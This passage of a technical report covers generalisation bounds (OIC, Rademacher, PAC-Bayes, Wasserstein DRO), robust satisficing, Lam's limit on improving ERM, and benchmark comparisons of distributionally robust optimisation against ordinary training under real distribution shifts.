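OIC assumes that small changes in the data lead to small changes in the decision. The newsvendor's cost has a sharp corner where the order equals demand, but the formula still works if demand has a smooth distribution. If the shop's demand were equally likely to take any value between 10 and 30, the correction would be 10/n, or 0.1 for 100 days of records. To calculate the correction from data, the owner would have to estimate the probability density of demand near the chosen order. In the original shop, demand is always 10, 20 or 30, so there is no density to estimate. With enough records, the ERM order is almost always exactly 20, and the bias shrinks much faster than 1/n.

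A more common difficulty arises with models that have many parameters, because the data may not determine the second derivatives well. Iyengar and colleagues tested the correction on a public dataset of about 6,500 wines, predicting quality ratings from chemical measurements. The cost counted only the part of each squared error above a threshold. They trained on some of the wines and used the rest to approximate the true cost. The table gives costs multiplied by 100.

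| Model, parameters | Training wines | Training cost | OIC | Five-fold | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 13 | 650 | 34.5 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 36.7 |
| Quadratic, 92 | 650 | 24.2 | 41.0 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Quadratic, 92 | 1,950 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Neural network, 185 | 1,950 | 27.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 37.1 |

OIC was almost exact for the linear model but corrected less than half of the gap for the quadratic model with 650 wines. Cross-validation overshot by about as much as OIC fell short, because its quadratic models were trained on even fewer wines. For the neural network, the two errors were similar in size, but OIC took about 3 minutes and cross-validation took 14. A modified version of OIC that avoids second derivatives took about four seconds and gave 34.9. These models are tiny by modern machine learning standards, and Iyengar and colleagues advise against using OIC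 for models with so many parameters that the influence estimates become unstable.

Correcting the average bias does not make an individual estimate more accurate. In the mean-estimation problem, OIC multiplies s² by 1.2, which also magnifies its random variation. Measured against the target of 1.10, the root mean square error is 0.47 for ERM's estimate and 0.51 for OIC's. In theory, the correction does not harm accuracy in large samples, but with ten records it does so slightly. A corrected estimate is most useful for comparing methods whose training costs are too low by different amounts. For example, ERM and a cautious portfolio rule may rank in the wrong order until the user corrects both costs.

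Such comparisons bring back the optimizer's curse if the user reports the winner's corrected cost as a forecast. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) bounds the bias when K-fold cross-validation is used to pick the best of M candidates. For each fold, add up the variances of the candidates' scores and take the square root. The bias is at most the average of these square roots over the folds, multiplied by (M − 1)/M if the scores are positively correlated. They usually are, because every candidate is scored on the same held-out records. For four candidates with positively correlated scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bound is 0.075. A user who needs a tighter guarantee can keep a final set of records out of the whole process and use it once, to evaluate the winner.

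## Bounding the cost on unseen data

An estimate that is right on average may still be too low in half of all samples. A generalisation bound adds a margin so that this seldom happens. In its usual form, it guarantees that with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training sample,

v(x) ≤ vₙ(x) + margin, for every decision x at once.

A bound that holds for every decision at once needs a wider margin than a bound for a single decision. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the user fixes a decision before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of √(log(1/η)/(2n)), which is 0.039 for 1,000 records and 95% confidence. But a learner picks the decision after seeing the data and favours one whose training cost happens to be low. If there are M possible decisions, we can allow each a failure probability of η/M, so that the chance of any failure is at most η. The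 margin becomes √(log(M/η)/(2n)), which is 0.070 for a thousand decisions and 0.092 for a million.

A margin that holds in both directions also limits the excess cost, which is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true optimal cost. If the training cost and true cost of every decision differ by at most g, then for ERM

v(x̂) ≤ vₙ(x̂) + g ≤ vₙ(x₀) + g ≤ v(x₀) + 2g.

A bound on the true cost can serve as a budget. A bound on the excess cost limits how much a better decision could save, but it cannot serve as a budget because v(x₀) is unknown.

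### A complexity bound for regularised ERM

With infinitely many decisions, log M is infinite, so a measure of complexity replaces it. Rademacher complexity measures how well the decisions can fit pure noise. Each record is given a random plus or minus sign, and the complexity is how closely the best-fitting decision can match those signs on average.

Consider absolute-loss regression with inputs of length at most 1, outputs between −1 and 1, and the penalty λ‖x‖₂. Setting all coefficients to zero gives an objective of at most 1, so the penalised solution must satisfy λ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1. Its coefficients therefore have length at most B = 1/λ. The best match between predictions and random signs is B/n times the length of the sum of the signed inputs. Random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so that sum has a typical length of at most √n, and the complexity is at most B/√n. The standard bound is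 then

v(x) ≤ vₙ(x) + 2B/√n + (1 + B) √(log(1/η)/(2n)), whenever ‖x‖₂ ≤ B.

With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.24 for λ = 0.5 and 1.06 for λ = 0.1. The second margin is useless because always predicting zero has a cost of at most 1. The bound does not depend on the number of features. It holds only if the user fixes λ in advance or divides η among the candidate values.

A stronger penalty also raises the training cost, so a smaller margin need not mean a smaller bound. Li and colleagues quote a bound on the excess cost that includes this effect. If a decision's training cost is within a of the minimum, then with probability at least 1 − η its excess cost is at most

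a + 24C/√n + 2M √(log(2/η)/(2n)).

Here M is the highest possible cost and C, the entropy integral, measures the variety of cost functions that the decisions can produce. If the penalty is never negative, a is at most λ times the penalty on ERM's decision. The constants are large. With 1,000 records and C = 1, the middle term alone is 0.76. Such a bound indicates how fast the excess cost falls as data accumulate, but it is a poor forecast of how large that cost is.

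### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior but do not require it to be true. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The prior Π is a distribution over decisions, such as the coefficients of a regression, and the user fixes it before seeing the data. After training, the learner draws its decision from another distribution, Q. For costs between 0 and 1, a bound that builds on work by David McAllester and Andreas Maurer guarantees, with probability at least 1 − η and for every Q at once,

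average true cost ≤ average training cost + √((KL(Q‖Π) + log(2√n/η)) / (2n)),

where both averages are over decisions drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖Π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior.

Suppose the divergence is 5, there are 1,000 records and the confidence level is 95%. Then log(2√n/η) is 7.14, and the margin is √(12.14/2000) = 0.078. If the average training cost is 0.10, the average true cost is at most 0.178. A divergence of 5 corresponds to narrowing an even spread over many decisions to one in 148 of them.

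The proof has three steps:

1. Let Δ be the gap between the true and training cost of a fixed decision. Over repeated samples, exp(2nΔ²) averages at most 2√n. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after averaging over the prior.
2. By Markov's inequality, the prior average of exp(2nΔ²) is at most 2√n/η in a share 1 − η of samples.
3. For any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖Π) plus the logarithm of the prior average of exp(g). Setting g = 2nΔ² and taking square roots gives the bound.

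The bound holds even if good decisions are improbable under the prior. A poor prior forces Q further from it, which widens the margin to 0.17 for a divergence of 50 and 0.50 for 500. At 2,000 the margin exceeds 1, so the bound is useless, though still valid. A wrong likelihood can make the Bayesian cost estimates discussed earlier far too low, but a wrong model cannot affect a PAC-Bayes bound in this way because the bound starts from the recorded costs.

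The bound requires independent records, bounded costs and a prior that does not depend on the sample the bound is calculated from. A prior fitted to the training labels, like the one for LoRA described earlier, would invalidate the first step. The user could instead fit the prior on some of the records and calculate the bound from the rest. The bound applies to the average cost of decisions drawn at random from Q. If the cost is convex in the decision, the cost of the average decision is no higher than this average, so the bound covers it too.

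The divergence is hard to keep small in large models. Suppose training only halves the variance of each weight in a network with a million weights and leaves its mean unchanged. If the weights have independent normal distributions, each adds 0.097 to the divergence, for a total of about 97,000. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take nearly five million records.

Instead of a prior, Ortega uses the learner's average behaviour across samples as the reference, which gives the lowest average divergence of any fixed reference. But someone with a single training sample can't observe this average directly, though they can always write down a prior.

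### Bounds for DRO, and why dimension matters

DRO's worst-case cost is at least the true cost whenever the ambiguity set contains P0. This gives a generalisation bound, but the Wasserstein radius needed for the set to contain P0 shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d) when each outcome consists of d > 2 quantities.

This is because the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in expected value over all functions with slope at most 1. Some of these functions have nothing to do with the user's problem, such as the distance from an outcome to the nearest record, which is zero at every record and positive everywhere else. Suppose each outcome consists of ten independent normal quantities with standard deviation 1, and there are 100 records. Under P0, this function averages at least 2.0, so a typical ball needs a radius of about 2 or more to contain P0.

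Far less is enough to protect a particular decision. In the same example, if the cost of a fixed decision has slope at most 1, then with 95% confidence its true cost exceeds its training cost by at most 0.24. This bound is the same whether there is one quantity or a thousand.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, builds a general theory on this difference. The main result is that a radius of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough for the following to hold with high probability for every decision at once:

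true cost ≤ worst-case cost + a remainder of order 1/n.

Unlike the earlier guarantees for such a radius, this one covers finite samples and is not limited to linear models. Gao first bounds how far the training cost of one decision can fall below its true cost, based on how sharply the cost varies with the outcome. Gao then extends the bound to all decisions, which brings back a measure of complexity. The constants depend only mildly on dimension in applications such as portfolio choice and newsvendor problems with extra information about each day. The theorem requires conditions on P0 and the costs, so it does not cover every high-dimensional problem.

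The result also supports regularising with a penalty on either the steepest slope of the cost or, for a ball of order 2, the root mean square of its gradient at the training points. In the order-2 case, if the gradient changes at a rate of at most ħ, the worst-case increase differs from ρ times this root mean square by at most ħρ², where ρ is the radius of the ball. In the mean-estimation problem, the increase is 2ρ√vₙ + ρ², and the gradient penalty accounts for the first term. The remaining ρ² is of order 1/n when ρ is of order 1/√n.

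Another argument avoids the complexity of the full set of decisions. If the ambiguity set contains P0, then

v(x̂) ≤ worst-case cost of x̂ ≤ worst-case cost of x₀,

where x̂ is now the DRO decision. The excess cost is therefore at most the worst-case increase in the cost of x₀, however many other decisions there are. As Lam (2021) notes in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, Zeng and Lam obtained such a bound with a distance based on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two outcomes are. For bounded kernels, a sample's distance from P0 shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension. The price is that the cost of x₀ must be smooth in the sense the kernel defines.

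These guarantees apply to radii that shrink, but a lasting shift requires a fixed radius. Li and colleagues report that Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick proved bounds for a fixed radius in 2023 that do not depend on dimension. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) also fixes the radius. It studies adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Its results cover attackers who can make small changes without penalty and larger ones with a penalty. For classification, they also cover a worst case that both moves and reweights the records.

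For the version that only moves records, the bound applies to the difference between the lowest worst-case cost around the sample and the lowest worst-case cost around P0. If costs lie between 0 and β and the sample has n records, the probability that one exceeds the other by 2Dₙ + ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²n/β²). Dₙ measures the complexity of the cost functions and, under suitable conditions, shrinks to zero as n grows. With β = 1 and 1,000 records, ε is 0.039 at 95% confidence.

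DRO can therefore estimate the cost under the worst shift within the radius. They also show that the decision learned from the sample is nearly optimal against that worst case, so its cost under any target distribution within the radius of P0 is at most slightly above the worst-case optimum. Under a mild shift, the actual cost could be far lower.

### One robustness measure for all three methods

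Wang and Wang use a single quantity to try to explain why priors, penalties and worst cases all generalise. They take a ball of distributions around an estimate of P0, such as the empirical distribution. The robustness measure L of a decision is the largest difference between its expected cost under any distribution in the ball and the lowest cost under the estimate. Their version of DRO picks the decision with the smallest L, written L*. If the ball contains P0, the true cost of that decision is within L* of the lowest cost under the estimate and within 2L* of the decision's cost under the most extreme distribution in the ball.

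If only cost increases count, this method is ordinary DRO, and L* is DRO's cost estimate minus ERM's. The bound is then the coverage argument in another form. After two days with a demand of 30, a ball of radius 5 gives the shop an L* of 5 and a cost of at most 5 for an order of 30. The true cost is 10, and the bound fails because P0 is outside the ball, at a distance of 10 from the sample. Wang and Wang call such bounds stronger than probabilistic ones because they hold with certainty, but this certainty comes from assuming that the ball contains P0. With random data, that assumption holds only with some probability.

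For Bayesian methods, the bound comes from Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity exceeds L with probability at most its average divided by L. In the mean-estimation problem with a correct model, the Bayesian cost estimate was 1.09 and the true optimal cost was 1. The bound guarantees with 95% probability that the decision's cost is within 41.8 of the true optimal cost, while a direct calculation from the posterior gives 0.35. This probability is over the user's beliefs about P0, not over repeated samples, so the guarantee's reliability depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

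This guarantee extends to regularised methods through their claimed equivalence with a Dirichlet process prior, but that equivalence fails for the lasso with squared error. The theorems do not give a value for L* in any of the three cases, or a rate at which it shrinks with n. Minimising an upper bound need not reduce the quantity it bounds, so Wang and Wang's conclusion that DRO reduces generalisation errors does not follow. In the shop example, for instance, DRO left every order unchanged.

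### Bounds when the target distribution differs

Li and colleagues bound the excess cost in the target environment for ERM, DRO and a newer method called robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023. Instead of a radius, the user of robust satisficing sets an acceptable cost τ, somewhat above ERM's training cost. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

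E_P[h(x, ξ)] ≤ τ + k × (Wasserstein distance from P to the empirical distribution), for every distribution P.

The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected cost can rise above τ as the true distribution moves away from the empirical one. There is no ambiguity set, so the guarantee covers shifts of any size but weakens as they grow.

Like the earlier ERM bound, each bound includes the difference between the two optimal costs and a statistical error. The other terms depend on the method. D is the distance between the true and target distributions, S is the steepest slope of the cost over all decisions, and a is the gap between τ and ERM's training cost.

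| Method | Effect of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | S × D | 0 |
| DRO with radius r | S × (D − r), or 0 if r ≥ D | worst-case increase in the cost of x₀ at radius r |
| Robust satisficing | k × D | a |

For DRO, the original bound uses the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in a ball around P0. This distance is at most D − r if the target is outside the ball. The proofs assume bounded outcomes and costs. They avoid the slow rate in high dimensions because they compare expected costs rather than whole distributions.

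A larger radius reduces the term for the uncovered shift but increases the term for robustness. Suppose that in absolute-loss regression the coefficients may have length up to 5, the best coefficients have length 2, and the target inputs are 0.1 away from the old ones. The two terms add up to 0.5 for ERM. For DRO they add up to 0.35 at a radius of 0.05, 0.20 at 0.1 and 0.60 at 0.3. Earlier bounds for DRO only got worse as the radius grew, so they could not show this trade-off.

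Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with the cost |1 − xξ|. Here x can be seen as the opening of a valve, from 0 to 1, and ξ as the strength of a pump that should deliver one litre per minute. In all the records, ξ is 1. ERM opens the valve fully, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. With a = 0.6, robust satisficing opens it to 0.4, which gives a cost of 0.6 when ξ is 1 but lowers k to 0.4. The table shows what happens when a stronger pump replaces the old one, using a radius of 0.5 for DRO.

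| New pump strength | Method | Excess cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | ERM | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | DRO | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | Robust satisficing | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 | ERM | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | DRO | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | Robust satisficing | 0.20 | 1.40 |

Robust satisficing does much better after the large change and worse after the small one. Its advantage also depends on the direction of the change. If the new pump were weaker, a valve opened to 0.4 would always deliver less than one opened fully.

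#### What the user knows about the shift

To compare the two robust methods fairly, Li and colleagues give both the same information. In one case, the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. The user sets DRO's radius to that size, and sets τ in robust satisficing to the worst cost that ERM's decision could have within that distance. The costs of robustness are then about equal, but the comparison favours DRO because its radius covers the whole shift, while robust satisficing still has a term of k × D.

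In the other case, the user knows the direction of the change but must guess its size. DRO's radius is the distance to the guessed target, and τ is the cost of ERM's decision under that target. Robust satisficing now has the lower cost of robustness, because it protects against one specific change while DRO protects against the worst change of the same size. It also has the smaller shift term if the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/S times the true distance. If k/S = 0.4, for example, the guess must be at most 60% of the true distance. If the guess is correct or too large, DRO's shift term is zero but its cost of robustness is still higher, so the bounds do not show which method is better.

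The first experiments concern a newsvendor with two products. Demand for each is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. An unsold unit costs 1, and a missed sale costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. The shop can stock at most 105 units in total. Every method uses the fact that only the means can shift. Without this restriction, ordinary Wasserstein DRO would give the same orders as ERM.

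Li and colleagues tested the case where only the size of the shift was known by trying 500 random directions for each size. Overall, DRO had lower costs than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM. DRO's protection came from ordering more of the second product. This helped a lot when demand for that product rose but hurt when demand for the first rose, so the improvement over ERM was far from uniform.

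When the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16 and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that. If demand rose mainly for the second product and the guess was much too low, both robust methods could beat ERM, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. DRO did better than robust satisficing when the guess was much too high. If demand rose mainly for the first product, robust satisficing got worse quickly as the guess grew, and DRO also became worse than ERM at large overestimates. Knowing the direction of a shift therefore helps little if the method protects against a shift in a different direction.

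In the second application, a planner chooses the initial stock for each store in a network of ten. Once demand is known, the planner can move goods between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand at each store has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 7. Demand across the network then shifts upwards by a distance of 4, which is only 1.3 units per store if the stores share it equally. The planner knows the direction of the shift but not its size.

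When the planner underestimated the shift, both robust methods generally had lower costs than ERM, which stocked too little. Robust satisficing did best when the estimate was far too low. When the planner overestimated the shift, the results depended on the price of initial stock. At 5 per unit, DRO filled the stores so quickly that later corrections cost almost nothing. Increasing its radius further only added unneeded stock, and its total cost was well above that of the other two methods. At 20 per unit, DRO bought less stock and could beat robust satisficing, which kept adding stock almost in proportion to the estimated shift.

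### Why bounds do not rank the methods

An upper bound can be high because the cost is high or because the proof is loose, so the table of bounds may not rank the methods by their actual cost. With a new pump strength of 1.2, for example, ERM and DRO open the valve equally far and have the same cost, but DRO's bound is two and a half times ERM's.

The error can also favour DRO. In the regression example, DRO's two terms were 0.20 at the best radius and ERM's were 0.50. ERM's figure uses the steepest slope of any permitted decision, which is 5. But with unlimited data, ERM picks x₀, whose slope is only 2, so moving the inputs by 0.1 can raise its cost by at most 0.20. In general, if ERM picks x₀, its cost under any target in the ball rises by at most the worst-case increase for x₀, which is exactly DRO's bound when the radius equals the size of the shift. DRO's smaller bound therefore does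 not show that it gives better decisions.

The same caution applies to the guarantees that assume no distribution shift. A PAC-Bayes margin of 0.078 and a complexity margin of 0.24 mostly reflect what the user assumed about the problem, so we need to compare the costs themselves to rank the methods.

### Lam's limit on improving ERM

Lam makes such a comparison for smooth problems with large samples and no shift. The theorem covers any method that reduces to ERM when its tuning parameter λ is zero, provided that λ shrinks to zero as n grows. No such method can improve on the distribution of ERM's excess cost to first order.

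The argument is easiest to follow when the decision is a single number. Near its minimum, v is approximately a parabola, so the excess cost of a decision x is about (H/2)(x − x₀)², where H is the second derivative. Sampling error moves the decision by about Y/√n, where Y is normal with mean zero. The penalty or radius moves it by a further λK, where K is a constant. The excess cost is therefore approximately

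(H/2) × (Y²/n + 2λKY/√n + λ²K²).

The first term is ERM's excess cost. The middle term averages to zero because positive and negative values of Y are equally likely, so it only adds variability. The last term is never negative. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the last two terms become negligible compared with ERM's excess cost. If λ shrinks more slowly, the last term dominates and the method does worse than ERM. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the excess cost is higher on average than ERM's and varies more. Anyone who prefers a lower excess cost, and whose dislike of it grows at least in proportion to its size, should therefore prefer ERM or be indifferent.

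This is consistent with the well-known result that a suitable ridge penalty always reduces the average error, because the reduction is of a smaller order. In the mean-estimation problem with a true mean of 1, the best ridge strength is 1/n, which reduces the average excess cost from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). With ten records, it falls from 0.100 to 0.091. With 1,000 records, the average gain is about 0.000001, while in a typical sample ridge and ERM differ by around 0.00006 in either direction. A ridge strength of 1/√n would give nearly double ERM's excess cost.

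Lam proves versions for penalties, for phi-divergence DRO and for Wasserstein DRO with costs that are convex in the outcome. In the Bayesian version, a posterior average and a standard estimate plugged into the same parametric model perform equally well to first order. Adding a penalty to either cannot help. The theorem does not show that ERM matches a correct parametric model. If demand is normal and unsold units and missed sales cost the same, ERM's order is the sample median, while someone who knows that demand is normal can order the sample mean. In large samples, the excess cost of the median is 57% higher than that of the mean.

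The theorem concerns decisions, so it does not conflict with using DRO to set a budget. At a radius of order 1/√n, DRO's worst-case cost is a reliable bound, but its decisions can be worse than ERM's to first order. Gao's guarantee holds for all decisions simultaneously, so a user with plenty of data can keep ERM's decision and use its worst-case cost as the budget.

The theorem applies only if the decision responds smoothly to small changes in the data and in λ, λ affects the decision, and the number of quantities in the decision stays fixed as n grows. Lam acknowledges cases outside these limits. When there are many more features than a small sample can support but only a few matter, the lasso can do far better than ERM. In some non-smooth problems, ERM's excess cost shrinks only as 1/√n, and Duchi and Namkoong found examples where DRO with a particular phi-divergence makes it shrink as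 1/n. Some inventory methods beat ERM at every sample size when the form of the demand distribution is known. A firm that solves many similar problems can also gain by pulling their solutions towards a common value.

The theorem does not cover distribution shift, because it concerns costs under P0 and requires λ to shrink to zero. In the office-block example, the shop's owner could beat ERM by using knowledge of the shift's direction, which no amount of old data would supply.

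## Testing the methods on real distribution shifts

Theory does not settle which method gives the best decisions after a lasting shift, so researchers have trained many thousands of models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. The results often depend more on the setup of the comparison than on the method.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test uses the same class of model for every method, such as a linear model, a neural network or a tree ensemble (many decision trees whose predictions are combined). If an experimenter applies DRO to a neural network and ERM to a tree ensemble, accuracy may differ only because trees suit the data better. Matched comparisons have become easier to run. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library with 14 versions of DRO and 9 kinds of model, which combine into 79 methods.

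The methods also need equal tuning effort, and the experimenter should state which data the tuning may use. These rules can decide which method wins, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ERM with its usual settings classifies 75% of target records correctly. DRO has ten possible settings, whose accuracies on the target are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 73% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Accuracy on held-out training data does not predict which setting will do best on the target.

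| Tuning rule | ERM (%) | DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM untuned, DRO tuned on training data | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| ERM untuned, DRO tuned on target data | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Both tuned on target data, ten settings each | 79.6 | 77.6 |

The last row assumes that ERM's ten settings vary as much as DRO's, around a mean of 75%. DRO outperforms ERM only in the second row, where it alone has access to the target.

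These figures also assume that the experimenter can measure accuracy on the target exactly. With 250 target records, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so much of the apparent difference between settings would be due to chance. After choosing the best setting, the experimenter needs a second target sample to evaluate it.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways to choose model settings. In one task, models trained on Californian census data predicted whether people in Puerto Rico earned more than $50,000 a year. Three of the methods chose settings using only Californian data, based on average accuracy, accuracy in the worst group or the gap between groups, and they led to similar results in Puerto Rico. The fourth used Puerto Rican records and substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. The candidates therefore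 included good DRO settings, but these could not be identified from the Californian data.

Someone with labelled target records could also add them to the training data, so a fair test should include ERM trained on the combined data.

### Knowing how the target differs

A distribution shift can change which inputs are common (covariate shift) or how outputs depend on inputs (concept shift). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* describes a way to separate the two. The method constructs a shared distribution that favours inputs common in both the training and target data, then measures the change in cost in three steps.

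Suppose a classifier's error rate in the training population is 10% for younger people and 20% for older people. In the target population, the rates are 10% and 30%. Younger people make up 80% of the training population, 20% of the target population and half of the shared distribution.

| Inputs | Relationship between inputs and outputs | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 12 |
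| Shared | Training | 15 |
| Shared | Target | 20 |
| Target | Target | 26 |

Of the 14-point increase, 5 points come from concept shift and 9 from the change in inputs. Giving older people more weight in training could help with the 9 points, but it could not show how the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed.

Concept shift seems to be more common than covariate shift in tabular data (data in rows and columns). *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk by Namkoong based on the same research programme, reports that concept shift was the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations where performance fell significantly. Research on robust methods has concentrated on covariate shift instead.

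In the Californian example, one cause of the lost accuracy was that the original data did not record fluency in English, which affects income differently in Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish. Adding this variable cut a tree ensemble's loss of accuracy from about 10 points to about 2. All 22 methods in the comparison improved, so the new variable helped more than the choice between ERM and DRO. It made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

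A model's design can also reduce its accuracy under distribution shift. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found that much of the loss of accuracy on one medical-image dataset came from batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals. They considered the dataset less useful for comparing methods under shift.

### What the benchmarks found

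Liu and colleagues' study is the largest test of DRO on natural shifts in this report. It has had several versions. The latest, with Tianyu Wang as first author, is the 2026 benchmark that Li and colleagues cite as an example of testing in target environments.

The first version covered five sources of data on income, home moves, health insurance, road accidents and taxi rides. It compared 22 methods, including five kinds of DRO, on seven pairs of training and target populations. For each pair, the experimenters tried 200 combinations of settings per method and chose among them using held-out data from the training population. DRO was competitive on three of the seven pairs and did worse on the others. Tree ensembles were among the best methods on six, but they lost about as much accuracy between training and target populations as other models did, so their advantage probably came from fitting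 the original data better.

This first comparison failed to meet the standard of a single model class because the experimenters applied DRO to neural networks but used tree ensembles for several rival methods. The 200 combinations also had to cover both the network's settings and DRO's own, so the search for DRO was less thorough than the search for an ordinary network.

In a later version of their work, Liu and colleagues tested 60,000 combinations of methods and settings. They found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that their performance varied with the type of shift. The model class and the way settings were chosen mattered more than the shape or radius of the ambiguity set.

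Namkoong found that DRO was unreliable even when judged by the worst-performing US state instead of the average, and that its worst-case distribution did not resemble the real targets. The researchers also trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from Kullback–Leibler DRO. In predicting health insurance, this improved accuracy in the worst of 50 targets but greatly reduced it overall.

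Other benchmarks gave mostly similar results. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) included group DRO, which guards against changes in the proportions of known groups. According to *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), the TableShift benchmark covered 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model, and methods designed for shifts did not consistently beat tree ensembles. The same paper describes a comparison of ten such methods with ERM on three large regression datasets, and Wild-Time, a benchmark of changes over time with 13 methods. No method consistently beat ERM in either.

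More favourable results usually come from papers that propose a method. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) used the same network for every method on 14 tabular datasets, with 15 runs each. The paper's own version of DRO performed best on more datasets than ordinary training or any of four other versions of DRO. The design is good, but the experimenters chose datasets with features that suit DRO, such as a strong shift or rare classes.

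Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, designed an ambiguity set that allows for covariate and concept shift. Their method, with settings chosen by ordinary cross-validation, predicted which customers would leave a company and which patients would die better than ERM did. Other methods for unfamiliar populations improved only modestly on ERM. This suggests that an ambiguity set designed around plausible shifts can help without target data, although two tasks are too few to show how often.

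It is much easier for DRO to win on an artificial shift. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tests a least-squares problem with cost ‖(A₀ + ξA₁)x − b‖², where A₀, A₁ and b are fixed. The experimenters drew ξ from a range centred on zero and then widened the range for testing. All the DRO methods had a significantly lower test cost than ERM. Since ξ averages zero, the expected cost is

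‖A₀x − b‖² + Var(ξ) ‖A₁x‖².

Widening the range from ±0.5 to ±5.5, the largest change tested, multiplies the variance by 121. Any method that keeps ‖A₁x‖ small, including a suitable penalty, is therefore likely to do well. Real distribution shifts are seldom this close to the one the method guards against.

### When DRO and ERM reach the same classifier

The weak results for DRO had precedents in theory. In 2018 Hu and colleagues identified conditions under which DRO and ERM choose the same classifier. The simplest case is when the cost is the number of mistakes. Suppose an opponent can give any record up to twice its usual weight. The opponent doubles the weight of the misclassified records, turning error rates of 10% and 15% into 20% and 30%. The worst case depends only on the error rate and never falls as that rate rises, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes remains the best choice.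 Other phi-divergence balls give different numbers but rank the classifiers in the same order. In practice, training minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, and DRO can then choose a different classifier from ERM.

Zhai and colleagues found another reason in 2022, which applies to models large enough to fit every training record. If every record has a cost of zero, so does every reweighting of the records, and the opponent cannot raise the cost. Many sets of parameters may fit perfectly, so the result depends on which set the training algorithm reaches.

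A linear model with three coefficients is fitted to two records. The first has inputs (1, 0, 1) and output 1, and the second has inputs (0, 1, 1) and output −1. Gradient descent on squared error starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly adds multiples of the two input vectors. The only combination of those vectors that fits both outputs is (1, −1, 0). Changing the weights of the records therefore alters the path and speed of gradient descent but not the final coefficients.

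A penalty prevents the model from fitting both records perfectly, so the weights affect the errors. With a ridge strength of 1 and equal weights that sum to one, both errors are 0.67 in size. Giving the second record nine tenths of the weight cuts its error to 0.40 and raises the other to 1.13. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, because the records with more weight have influenced the coefficients more by then.

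This helps to explain what Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 when they applied group DRO to large networks. Group DRO minimises the highest average cost in any group:

minimise over x: the maximum, over groups g, of the average training cost in group g.

This is DRO with an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the groups, because the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest cost. Sagawa and colleagues found that, in large networks, it improved results for the worst group only with strong regularisation or early stopping. Otherwise, the networks could fit all the training groups almost perfectly and still do badly on new members of the smallest group.

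### Group DRO in recent models

Later work has tried to make group DRO more flexible. Jeong, Kahng and Kim argue in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a single classifier can be too restrictive when environments differ greatly. Another approach keeps most of a pretrained model fixed.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) applied group DRO to TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables. To classify a new record, TabPFN takes a weighted vote among the labelled training records. Kim and colleagues trained only a small component that adjusts the weights. They estimated the groups by clustering records with the same outcome, without using true group labels.

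In a simulation, two minority groups each made up 5% of the training data. Minority records received a median of 23% of their vote from their own group before the adjustment and 56% afterwards. For majority records, the median fell from 97% to 64%.

They also compared ERM and group DRO while training different parts of the same network. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, averaged over five datasets.

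| Part trained | Share of parameters | ERM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote adjustment | 0.016% | 47.3 | 72.6 |
| Decoder (the final part of the network) | 0.8% | 48.7 | 71.9 |
| All except the decoder | 99.2% | 48.4 | 68.9 |
| Whole network | about 100% | 48.0 | 69.0 |

Group DRO gained more than 20 points in every row, even when the whole network was trained. The collapse to ERM requires an almost perfect fit to the training data, which is harder to reach with bank or census records because people with identical records often have different outcomes.

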